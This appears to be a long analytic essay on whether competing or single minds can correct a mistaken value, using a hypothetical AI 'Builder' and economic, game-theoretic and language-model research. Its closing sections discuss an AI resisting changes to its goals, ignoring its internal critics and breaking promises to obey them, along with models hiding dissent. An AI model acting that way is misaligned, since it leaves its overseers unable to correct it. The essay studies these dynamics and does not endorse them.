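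Bostrom would rather change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that do their own thinking. But if one state does this and its neighbours don't, the neighbours grow faster, and selection between states undoes the policy's effect within that state. A state that foresees this may drop the policy before it falls behind. Since a singleton has no neighbours to compete with, he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution for long.

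Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic" for agents that remain conscious and keep their interest in things like art and friendship. Competition could drive them to extinction, or they could keep everything they own while other agents claim all the remaining resources, so that their share of the total falls towards zero. He regards even this peaceful decline as a disaster, because those resources could have gone to something worthwhile. The decline would also make errors harder to correct. A tiny group that still cared about the short-lived workers could propose that others care too, but it would have little power to get the proposal accepted or carried out.

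Bostrom worries about agents that would take over what eudaemonic agents need, but he doesn't want to eliminate non-eudaemonic agents. Property-owning robots that feel nothing, for example, might produce so much that eudaemonic agents end up with more resources overall, even with a smaller share.

Bostrom doubts that people who value flourishing could sustain it just by paying for it, without government intervention. More productive agents might rob the eudaemonic ones or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Eudaemonic agents or their offspring might adopt other values, and the group would shrink unless at least as many other minds adopted theirs. A million people might also all want flourishing minds to exist in the distant future, while each leaves the others to pay for it.

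Even open conflict might not eliminate the eudaemonic agents, because the sides would probably not divide neatly by values. If minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could exchange their loyalty for lasting protection. The ecological rule that the less efficient of two competitors dies out may not apply to them, since they could make bargains that plants can't. But Bostrom points out that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that forming it through conflict would be wasteful and dangerous.

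### Selection against persuasion

Minds can change their values, so good arguments might restore values that selection removes. In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of minds changing their values.

Take a lineage to be a mind and its successive copies. Let *z* be the weight a lineage gives to the workers' distress, from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the number of successors each of its members leaves in one period. The change in the population's average weight is

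Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

where a bar or an E marks an average over the population. The covariance term is the change due to selection, and it is negative if lineages that care more leave fewer successors. The other term is the average change within lineages, with faster-growing lineages counting for more. Persuasion acts on this term, and so does value drift.

Suppose half the population gives the workers a weight of 0.8 and grows by 10 percent, while the other half gives them 0.2 and grows by 30 percent. Meanwhile, a new argument raises everyone's weight by 0.05. Selection lowers the average weight by 0.025 and persuasion raises it by 0.05, so it rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If nobody thinks of another argument in the next period, only selection acts and the average falls. Selection continues as long as lineages with different values grow at different rates, but the same argument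 may persuade a mind only once.

Even a slight difference in growth is enough for one set of values to displace another. Suppose Builder's copies, which give the workers no weight, start as 1 percent of the population and grow 1 percent faster per period than Carer's copies, which make up the rest. The ratio of Builder's copies to Carer's grows by a factor of 1.01 each period, so they reach equal numbers after ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 462, periods. After another 462, Builder's copies make up 99 percent. Reaching equal numbers takes about fifteen months if a period is a day, and more than four and a half centuries if it is a year. Carer's arguments, however good, don't change this unless some of Builder's copies change their minds.

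If Carer converts a fixed proportion of Builder's copies in each period and no copies convert the other way, Builder's share of all copies settles at the level where its losses from conversion equal its gains from faster growth.

| Builder's copies converted per period | Their eventual share of the population |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| 1 in 400 | about 75 percent |
| 1 in 200 | about 50 percent |
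| 3 in 400 | about 24 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 0 |

Persuasion can therefore beat selection if it converts opponents at about the same rate as the difference in growth rates. Converting one opponent in a hundred is fairly easy in a year but hard in an hour.

Selection can also favor minds that resist persuasion. If one mind in a million grew 1 percent faster and ignored all arguments, its lineage would be as numerous as everyone else combined after about 1,388 periods, even if Carer had converted every other copy of Builder. Builder would have an obvious motive to create such a mind.

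### Three ways to escape selection

Bostrom thinks only a singleton can control selection. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds two other possibilities. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied and futures in which businesses or politicians compete under deliberately designed rules.

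His historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Better arguments would hardly have helped, because a village convinced that foraging was healthier would probably have lost its land to neighbours who went on farming.

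Recent history may make selection look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and still get by, though Assadi thinks this probably makes them less competitive. He explains that technology has been changing too fast for selection to remove practices that are a disadvantage at any one stage. If progress slows, selection will have time to remove such practices. Competition may also change what agents want, so even if they later gain control of their future, they will use it to pursue the altered values.

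A world government could prevent this by banning practices that are profitable but unwanted, though only for as long as it lasted. If it broke up into rival states after a million years, it would have governed for only a small part of the time the Earth can still support life.

Independent powers might also manage it by agreement, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their number, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Artificial minds might find such agreements easier if they could read one another's code, but they might also be better at cheating. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote innocent-looking software for checking nuclear disarmament that gave false results. The winning program could make an object with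 very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage. A group that nobody can conquer doesn't need to keep up with its rivals. Before farming peoples could cross the ocean, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep a way of life that farmers had displaced on the major continents. Far in the future, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies.

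Assadi finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. On that assumption, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't put numbers on these. Someone who chose 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would get a lower bound of 0.21. If there were also a 20 percent chance that humanity would go extinct or lose control to AI systems first, the bound would fall to about 0.17. Three equal numbers would each have to be below about 0.215 for their product to be below 1 percent. Someone who chose such numbers would have to be more than 78 percent sure of a world government, just as sure of strong coordination if there is no world government, and so on.

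The probabilities have to be conditional because the failures are probably related. States that trust each other too little to form a world government may also be unable to keep looser agreements. The true probability could be well above the bound, since a world government might form and then do nothing about selection. But the bound depends on the assumption that agents whose values make them less competitive lose unless something shields them from competition.

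### Postponing one's ends

Carl Shulman, whom Assadi credits with the earliest version of this argument he knows of, has challenged that assumption. Imagine two civilizations spreading through an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, while the other only wants to spread. Happy lives use up resources, but the first civilization could avoid this disadvantage by spreading as fast as possible and creating them only once there was no territory left to claim.

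Its space probes would need vast amounts of information to navigate and to build more probes, so one more instruction about what to do afterwards would hardly slow them down. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Even so small a difference would be decisive over an unlimited distance, but because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach. In the Builder and Carer example, reducing Builder's growth advantage from 1 percent to one part in a trillion would postpone parity from 462 periods to about 4.6 trillion.

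Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?* that someone who wants to make others happy in the distant future has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill the universe with copies of themselves. In his view, natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors, for example, end up with more of the wealth.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists may survive but expects them to remain a minority, because a selfish agent that could live for billions of years would have just as much reason to be patient. Tomasik also thinks competition may eliminate much of today's altruism, which comes from emotions rather than long-term planning. Powerful agents will keep helping one another because they benefit from cooperating, but it is less clear that anyone will keep caring about minds that can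 offer nothing in return, such as the workers.

Carer could keep up with Builder by driving its own workers just as hard and postponing better treatment until the last galaxy was claimed. But this wouldn't help workers who suffered during the race and existed for only an afternoon.

A method that preserves good values for billions of years would also preserve bad ones. If the instruction in the probes describes the wrong kind of life, they will fill whole galaxies with it. Shulman mentions an alternative in which the probes obey orders sent after them. A civilization could then correct the instruction while its probes were still on their way, as long as someone at home was still thinking about whether it was right.

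### When selection is too weak

The economist Robin Hanson has the opposite worry. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that human culture improved because groups copied one another's behaviour while selection removed the groups whose behaviour worked badly. This process requires enough variety between cultures, and enough selection pressure, to keep up with changes in the environment and with culture's tendency to drift. By "culture" he means norms that individuals can't easily change on their own. Business practices and technology are easier to vary, and he thinks they are still evolving well.

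Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine and disease put them under constant pressure. If one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into what Hanson considers a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, because of wealth, health and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

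Hanson thinks falling birth rates are the most plausible sign that norms have drifted in a harmful direction. He adds that small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group would be more than 32,000 times as large after three centuries. If present trends continued, such groups would eventually take over and become rich and peaceful, and then their norms would start to drift too.

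A world monoculture makes the problem worse because there are no neighbours to replace it when it goes wrong. The same could happen to a singleton whose members all thought alike, or to twelve states run by copies of one mind, since they would share a single culture. Hanson thinks human-level AI would add to the selection of cultures only if the AIs were free to evolve cultures independently of human ones.

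*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a writer who interviewed Hanson, agrees that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts his forecast that civilization will decline. The essay points out that the forecast relies on economic models in which innovation depends heavily on population, although innovation has been very unevenly spread through history. It also suggests that his reasoning may be circular. People want to save the parts of their culture that selection would remove, but by his account, resisting selection damaged the culture.

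The economist Nathan Nunn supports a more modest version of the worry. He argues that relying on tradition can be effective, but that traditions change slowly and may no longer be useful once the world has changed.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that selection doesn't guide, whether or not reasons guide it. Suppose campaigners convince a society that slavery is wrong, and it frees its slaves without becoming any better at surviving. This would be drift by Hanson's definition, though someone who judges changes by the reasons for them would call it a correction.

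### Survival is the wrong test

Hanson would reply that lineages with maladaptive values disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs values that last. But even though a value must survive to achieve anything this way, its survival isn't evidence that it is right. Tomasik mentions the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation. Selection worked against their way of life whether or not they were right about celibacy. As Bostrom puts it, if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory wouldn't be good.

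Selection tends to remove values that handicap their holders, so it improves a civilization's values only if wrong values are handicaps more often than right ones. Suppose a civilization has 60 right values and 40 wrong ones. If selection removes a quarter of the right values and three quarters of the wrong ones, 45 right and 10 wrong values remain, and the proportion that are right rises from 60 to 82 percent. If it instead removes half of the right values and a quarter of the wrong ones, 30 of each remain, and the proportion falls to 50 percent.

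There is some reason to expect the better result, since the present world is largely a product of competition and, as Assadi notes, contains many good things. But he adds that it would be strange to assume that fitness and moral worth always go together. Forethought observes that flight evolved more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, and suggests that people might likewise home in on a very good future. But wings evolved because flying helped animals survive, and selection would favor the right answer about the workers only if having that answer also helped with survival.

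Competition does favour civilizations that get the facts right, because one with false beliefs about its reactors will have accidents. Hanson told the interviewer that a future society might well abandon truth-seeking as a sacred value, and the interviewer replied that truth-seeking is probably too useful to lose. Both could be partly right, because competition might preserve research into reactors but eliminate research into who matters morally.

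Competition could even make the workers' situation worse. Tomasik thinks suffering is important for rapid learning, so the most productive workers might be those that suffer. With less competition, a civilization would have less need to make its workers learn as fast as possible. But he doubts this would end suffering, because minds might still learn from pain, or a civilization might choose to simulate the evolution of wild animals.

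Tomasik is also wary of theoretical predictions of dramatic change, because people can often easily construct convincing arguments for opposite conclusions. Bostrom and Hanson come close to providing an example. Bostrom expects good values to disappear because selection is too strong, while Hanson expects useful norms to decay because it is too weak. Both could be right about different values. Twelve rival states would be better protected against a value that ruins its holder, such as a ban on repairing old machinery, because the other eleven could survive if one failed. If a singleton held the same value, the whole civilization might fail. But if a mistaken value strengthens its holder, as exploiting the workers may, competition will spread it among the twelve.

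## Why noticing an error is not enough to repair it

Competition can spread a mistaken value by changing which minds hold power. But a wrong can also continue when the balance of power is stable and every power agrees that it is wrong. The civilization has then proposed a better view and detected the fault, and its powers may even have accepted the criticism, but nobody acts differently.

### Ten powers and one bad practice

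Suppose ten powers all use short-lived workers, and all ten have come to believe that the workers' distress matters. A power gains 3 units by using them, but all ten powers, including the user, then lose 1 unit each because they now mind the suffering wherever it happens. A power that stops gives up 3 units and avoids a loss of only 1, so it is 2 units better off continuing, whatever the others do. But when all ten continue, each gains 3 units and loses 10.

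| Powers that stop | Result for each power that stops | Result for each power that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7 |
| 1 | −9 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 |
| 9 | −1 | +2 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

A single authority over all ten powers could end the practice by decree and leave each power 7 better off. But the authority itself would first have to recognise that the practice is wrong, since it could just as easily order ten unwilling powers to use workers.

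Without such an authority, four of the powers could still each go from −7 to −6 by agreeing to stop together, even if the other six carried on. But a fifth power would do worse by joining (−5) than by staying out (−3), so a voluntary agreement might never get beyond four members.

The result also depends on how much the powers care about one another. Assadi points out that a group whose members all share one goal has no collective action problem in the strict sense. In this game, a power would stop on its own if it gave the other nine powers' losses more than two ninths as much weight as its own. But it might then lose ground to rivals that cared less, because selection favours whoever keeps the advantage.

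People at AI companies described a similar problem in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the step Anthropic would take by itself was to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Amodei left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies and, eventually, governments. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* adds that Anthropic was about to sell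 shares to the public and had commercial reasons to sound careful. The endorsements are therefore better evidence that rival companies recognize the problem than that they will solve it.

### Races that nobody wants to run

Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that a divided world may be unable to solve. An arms race is costly even if it never leads to war. If ten powers each spend a fifth of their income on weapons, they may all be exactly as safe as if none had, but a power that disarmed alone would be unable to defend itself against the other nine. If the workers build the weapons, any reform that slows their work will also look like a threat to security.

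Rivalry can make powers careless too. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, give the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. They argue that global institutions could end this kind of competition. Such institutions could also tax or sanction countries that leave a shared problem to others, and compensate those that do their part. In the ten-power game, a tax of more than 2 units on using workers would make every power stop using them.

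The other problem is a race to claim space. Bostrom cites a model by Robin Hanson which predicts that, without a singleton, colonists would use up the resources that everyone could have shared. Such a race would also leave little time for moral reflection. Ten powers might agree that they should work out which minds matter before they fill galaxies with them. They would lose little if they all paused for a hundred years, but a power that paused alone might find nothing left to claim.

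### Why rational powers fight

It is less obvious why such rivals would go to war, because war destroys things they could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives the example of two states disputing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon proves that such splits exist whenever the disputed goods are divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Even Builder and Carer, whose terminal values conflict, should therefore be able to find a division of resources that both prefer to war.

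Two rivals may fail to find a settlement they both prefer to war because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose they are fighting over $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If both are sure they would win, both value war at $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy them. Talking may not help, since each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength and may lose its advantage by revealing its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had no good way to correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

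Powers that know each other's strength exactly can still fail to reach a deal if they can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose two states are fighting over $100, war costs each of them $20, and whichever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Repeated dealings often make cooperation easier, but they don't help here because the one who is shot dead can't retaliate.

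A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose two powers dispute resources worth 100 units a year for ten years, and each would lose 100 units by fighting a war. The older power has a 70 percent chance of winning today, but only a 30 percent chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 600 to it (0.7 × 1,000 − 100). Both sides would do better than war if the rival gave the older power 65 units a year throughout. But next year the rival can cut this to just enough to prevent a war then, which is 170 in total over the remaining nine years (0.3 × 900 − 100). Even if the rival hands over everything in the first year, peace is worth only 270 to the older power, so it attacks. It does so because it fears the terms it will have to accept once it is weaker. As Fearon stresses, it needn't expect to be attacked later.

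Correcting an error can cause such a shift. If Carer frees its workers and its output falls, Builder can demand more from it the following year. Builder might promise not to, but nobody could make it keep the promise. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Carer might likewise keep its workers, even though it knows this is wrong, because it is afraid of becoming weaker than Builder.

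*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that both obstacles, especially the lack of trustworthy promises, create a significant risk that one state will attack before a rival succeeds. But Fearon grants that both obstacles are always present between states, so they can't explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. His theory shows that ten rational powers might fight, but it doesn't show how often they would.

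### What war does to correction

Even occasional wars could greatly delay correction. War kills critics along with everyone else, and an attack on one data centre could destroy every copy of a school of thought. War also gives governments a reason to keep secrets. If the workers make weapons, figures on their number and welfare become military information, and anyone who publishes them is suspected of spying.

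War can also end in conquest. If using workers makes a power stronger, the powers that use them most are more likely to win. The last victor would then be a singleton, with nobody outside it to object to its values. Force serves the better cause only when the side with the better values is also the stronger one, as Britain was when its navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade.

### The more who must agree, the less can change

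If the ten powers want to avoid both war and a single ruler, they can make their joint rules by agreement. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or group whose consent is needed to change the status quo. In Greece, parliament alone can change a law, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of changes that everyone prefers to the status quo or leaves it unchanged.

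Suppose the powers rate protection for the workers from 0 to 10 and the present rule is 2. Each power accepts a new rule only if it is closer to the level that power wants. A power that wants 4 accepts anything between 2 and 6, and one that wants 8 accepts anything above 2. If both have to consent, they can agree on any rule between 2 and 6. Adding a power that wants 6 changes nothing, because it accepts every rule the other two both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". But a power that wants 1 accepts only rules below 2, so adding it prevents any agreement and the rule stays at 2.

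The first two powers would also have vetoed any cut in protection from 2 to 0. Vetoes therefore block corruptions as well as corrections. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that having many veto players keeps deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland. He doesn't say whether stability is good, since that depends on what one thinks of the status quo.

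Vetoes can still block a larger share of bad changes than good ones if the powers can partly tell them apart. Suppose each of twelve powers holds a veto and, judging independently, would approve a good change 90 percent of the time and a bad one 50 percent of the time. Together they would pass about 28 percent of good changes and only about one bad change in 4,000. This protects a civilization very well if it already treats its workers well, but if it treats them terribly, the vetoes would block nearly three quarters of the proposals that would help them.

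The number of veto players, meaning those who must agree before a rule can change, can differ from the number of top-level powers. Twelve independent states can each reform their own laws without asking the others, and need unanimity only for rules that bind them all. Reform may be harder in a world republic with two chambers and a president than in any of those states, while a single machine needs no one else's agreement. Twelve powers that want exactly the same thing count as one veto player, just as copies with the same blind spot count as one critic.

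Several powers can also agree to give up their vetoes while remaining separate. The countries of what is now the European Union used to decide unanimously in their Council of Ministers, so every government had a veto. According to Tsebelis, the Single European Act of 1987 brought in voting by qualified majority, and within five years the countries had introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market. But any government could have refused to sign the Act, and one that profited from uncounted workers might well refuse a similar reform.

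Blocked reforms may not stay blocked. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to make more policy themselves when politicians can't change it, and he expects that the government or even the whole regime may fall. A civilization with too many vetoes might therefore correct its error through a coup, or replace the error with a worse one.

### Treaties, inspection and better promises

Independent powers do sometimes solve problems of this kind. Assadi mentions the successful worldwide campaign to limit CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. In the ten-power game, all ten could stop and threaten to start again if anyone cheated. A cheat would gain 2 a year until the others noticed, then lose 7 a year along with everyone else. Over a century, it would gain overall only if it stayed hidden for at least 78 years. But to punish a cheat, the powers would have to mistreat workers who had done nothing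 wrong, which they might by then refuse to do.

The powers could instead make cheats forfeit money. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and his colleagues that countries place large sums in escrow before signing environmental treaties, and lose the money if they break the terms. If inspectors caught a cheat in one year out of five, the expected yearly loss from a deposit of more than 10 units would exceed the yearly gain of 2 units from cheating. The powers would still need someone they all trusted to hold the money. Software could perhaps do this, and cryptographic escrow services already exist, though mainly criminals use them.

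Artificial minds might have other ways to overcome Fearon's two obstacles. Cryptographic methods could one day let a power prove, without revealing where its weapons are, that it can survive a first strike. Powers could also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. Assadi is not convinced that coordination will become nearly perfect. If artificial minds resemble today's neural networks, they may learn as little from reading one another's code as they would from a brain scan. A power could also sabotage a robot it helped build, much as the programmers in the disarmament contest rigged their inspection software.

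A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. Jebari and Adler discuss a plan by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to put weapons of mass destruction under controls that several separate authorities must release together. Each authority would have a veto, which suits a plan meant only to block the weapons' use, and the plan needs no world state. It would make the worst wars less likely and so give critics more time, but it wouldn't free any workers.

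If promises became unbreakable, ten powers could end the practice as surely as a singleton could. But they could also bind themselves to a mistake. If they signed an unbreakable treaty while they believed that only minds able to plan a life matter, they would have to keep it even after all ten had rejected that belief.

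## Whether a single mind can supply its own critics

A single mind can change a policy without anyone's permission, unlike ten powers bound by a treaty. If it could also produce its own critics, it might get the benefits of disagreement without the wars and vetoes that come with separate powers.

If Builder ruled alone, it could run a thousand copies of itself, educate each one differently, and ask them all to look for mistakes in how it treats the workers. It could also restart a version of itself from a century ago and show it the present, or simulate Carer and argue with the simulation. With no rival to gain ground in the meantime, it could let the workers of one city rest for ten years and, if that went well, extend the reform everywhere the next day.

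Bostrom similarly suggests that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. Such algorithms make varied copies of a program, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process. But he adds that the diversity would have to help the singleton achieve its goals. Builder wants proofs, so it has a reason to breed mathematicians who think differently from it, but not minds that care more about distress than about proofs. The trial in the city has the same weakness, since Builder would judge it by counting proofs.

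Internal critics need three things to correct a mistaken value. They have to be independent of the mind they criticise, or they will make the same mistake. They also need a motive to find and report faults, and enough power to get those faults corrected.

### Copies and earlier versions

Even exact copies, the least independent critics possible, may catch some mistakes that the original missed. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 language models by planting the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5 percent less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models evidently could correct themselves but usually didn't. Builders could make use of the difference by having each copy check another copy's work as if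 someone else had written it.

A second copy checking the first would catch fewer errors than it seems. When Tsui showed models real model mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. A second copy that did as well would miss about nine tenths of the mistakes. Tsui mainly tested models that don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones may do better. But most of the errors were in mathematics, logic or facts, where a careful second look can reveal the fault. A copy that rechecks a value, such as the rule that only planners matter, will probably find it as reasonable as before.

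Earlier versions are more useful against value drift. If the rulers had gradually lost their concern for the workers, a copy stored before the loss would still have it. But that copy would have to learn a century's worth of facts before it could judge a modern economy, and the lessons that changed its successors might change it too. If the founders were already wrong about the workers, every version in the archive would be wrong too.

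Builder could make its copies more independent by altering their values at random. Some would then care about distress, and others might care about something arbitrary, such as the colour of the factory walls. Builder would have to decide, using only its present values, which copies had noticed something important and which were just broken.

### Appointed opponents and sincere ones

Builder could instead order a copy to argue the workers' case. Human institutions have long assigned critics in this way. In 1587, the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and it kept the traditional post until 1983.

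The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed opponent works as well as a real one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get, but the researchers had scripted the messages they saw. The participants favoured a low award, but in some groups one apparent member argued for a high one. Some participants believed this member was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

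Nemeth, Brown and Rogers published the second experiment in 2001. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. One member was an accomplice who typed the same scripted objections in every group, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. In some of the devil's advocate groups the other members knew she believed her arguments, in others they knew she disagreed with them, and in the rest they didn't know her real opinion. Afterwards, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led people to find more solutions and more creative ones. A devil's advocate who was known to believe her arguments did no better than one who was known to disagree with them.

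Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind. Her experiments measured what people thought of, though, and people who think of more solutions don't necessarily make the correct decision.

Later studies broadly support her. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking only for information that supported their favourite option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups were less likely to persist with losing investments when they had both real disagreement and an appointed opponent. Roberto (2012) reports that groups with a devil's advocate did much better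 at solving a mystery than groups without one, but the experiment didn't include sincere dissenters for comparison. An appointed critic therefore seems better than none, but a poor replacement for someone who sincerely disagrees.

Language models have trouble even staying in an assigned role. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, told a model to look for the legitimate core of political statements, even when a fact check contradicted them. The model stayed in role in all 44 cases where it rated the statement's facts as plausible or better, in 18 of the 35 where it rated the statement as opinion or unverifiable, and in none of the 71 where it found distortion. The test used only 30 English statements, and another model judged whether the first had stayed in role. When a different model played the role, it stayed in it more often. Still, the pattern is bad for Builder, which most needs an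 advocate for the views it is sure are false. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), in which agents with assigned characters debated the clauses of a constitution, similarly warns about opponents who silently give in to the consensus.

Unlike a human committee, Builder could rewrite a copy of itself so that it really believes distress matters. But Builder would know that it had planted the belief, and Nemeth's participants weren't stimulated even by a devil's advocate they knew was sincere. It might help to alter some copies at random and keep Builder from learning which ones. Nemeth suggests a more modest method in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. People spend several days writing out why their own decision is wrong, then answer questions about it, a process she calls "like a clone of authentic dissent".

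### Critics who keep quiet or change nothing

Sincere critics don't help if they go along with the majority in public. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group that has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. An agent who sees that most others disagree with it hides its view with probability *c*. Having done so, it comes to believe what it said with probability *a*. Dissent that others can see makes them reconsider, and *γ* measures how much more often this moves them towards the right answer than away from it. A small minority with the right answer can grow only if *c* is below

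c* = γ / (γ + a)

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55, so the minority can win even if its members hide their views half the time. If *a* is 0.9, the limit falls to 0.4. If reconsidering is no more likely to lead towards the truth than away from it, *γ* is zero, and the minority can't grow even if everyone speaks freely. Builder's copies may well be in that position on the workers, because they would judge every new argument by the same mistaken test.

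Mansuri and colleagues also tested nine language models on puzzles, dividing the clues among the agents. Discussion helped more when the researchers told the agents to be honest and less when they told them to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering hid their dissent less often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily. They gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off.

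A single mind may be able to find objections that its copies don't voice by looking for traces of them in the copies' internal activity. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents in three of four models gave in to a unanimous majority, but their internal activity still carried the premise of their original answer. These premises were about facts, and the study doesn't claim that the models believed them.

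A single mind that supplies its own critics would still have to act on their criticism. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave different facts to different agents and let them discuss ethical and news issues. Discussion erased up to 72 percent of the most important facts, and the agents' final positions stayed close to what the underlying model had favoured from the start. Builder could likewise consult a thousand copies of itself and still follow its original plan.

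Builder might promise to obey any finding that most of its critics supported. But a singleton can by definition prevent internal threats to its supremacy, so Builder could probably break this promise. The critics' power is secure only if they are part of the mind that makes the decisions, and Builder may not want to include them.

### Why a mind would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much the system wants it. Bostrom makes much the same argument about final goals. A mind can judge a proposed change to its goals only by the goals it already has.

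Suppose Builder expects to make 100 discoveries if it keeps its goal, and 80 if it comes to care about the workers too. After that change, it would be happy with 80 discoveries and contented workers. But Builder now cares only about discoveries, so it refuses a change that would lose it 20 of them. It can refuse even if it understands the critic's argument perfectly, and it might stop listening if it expected the argument to change what it wants.

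The argument that a mind will resist changes to its goals has exceptions. A mind might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or it might already want to become more compassionate. Builder can also change its plans freely, because the argument covers only what it wants for its own sake. But a singleton has no rivals whose trust it needs, so it has less reason than any of twelve separate powers to change its goals to secure a bargain.

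*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. This may show that Builder could change without being irrational, but it doesn't give Builder a reason to change, since Builder still wants discoveries when it compares 100 with 80.

Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no physical computer could work out a realistic utility function, and that the argument therefore doesn't describe real systems. But Builder doesn't need an exact calculation to see that caring about the workers would lead it to make fewer discoveries. The objection is stronger against the assumption that future minds will have one explicit goal. If their values are as vague and conflicting as human values, critics will have more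 contradictions to point out.

### A mind that doubts its own values

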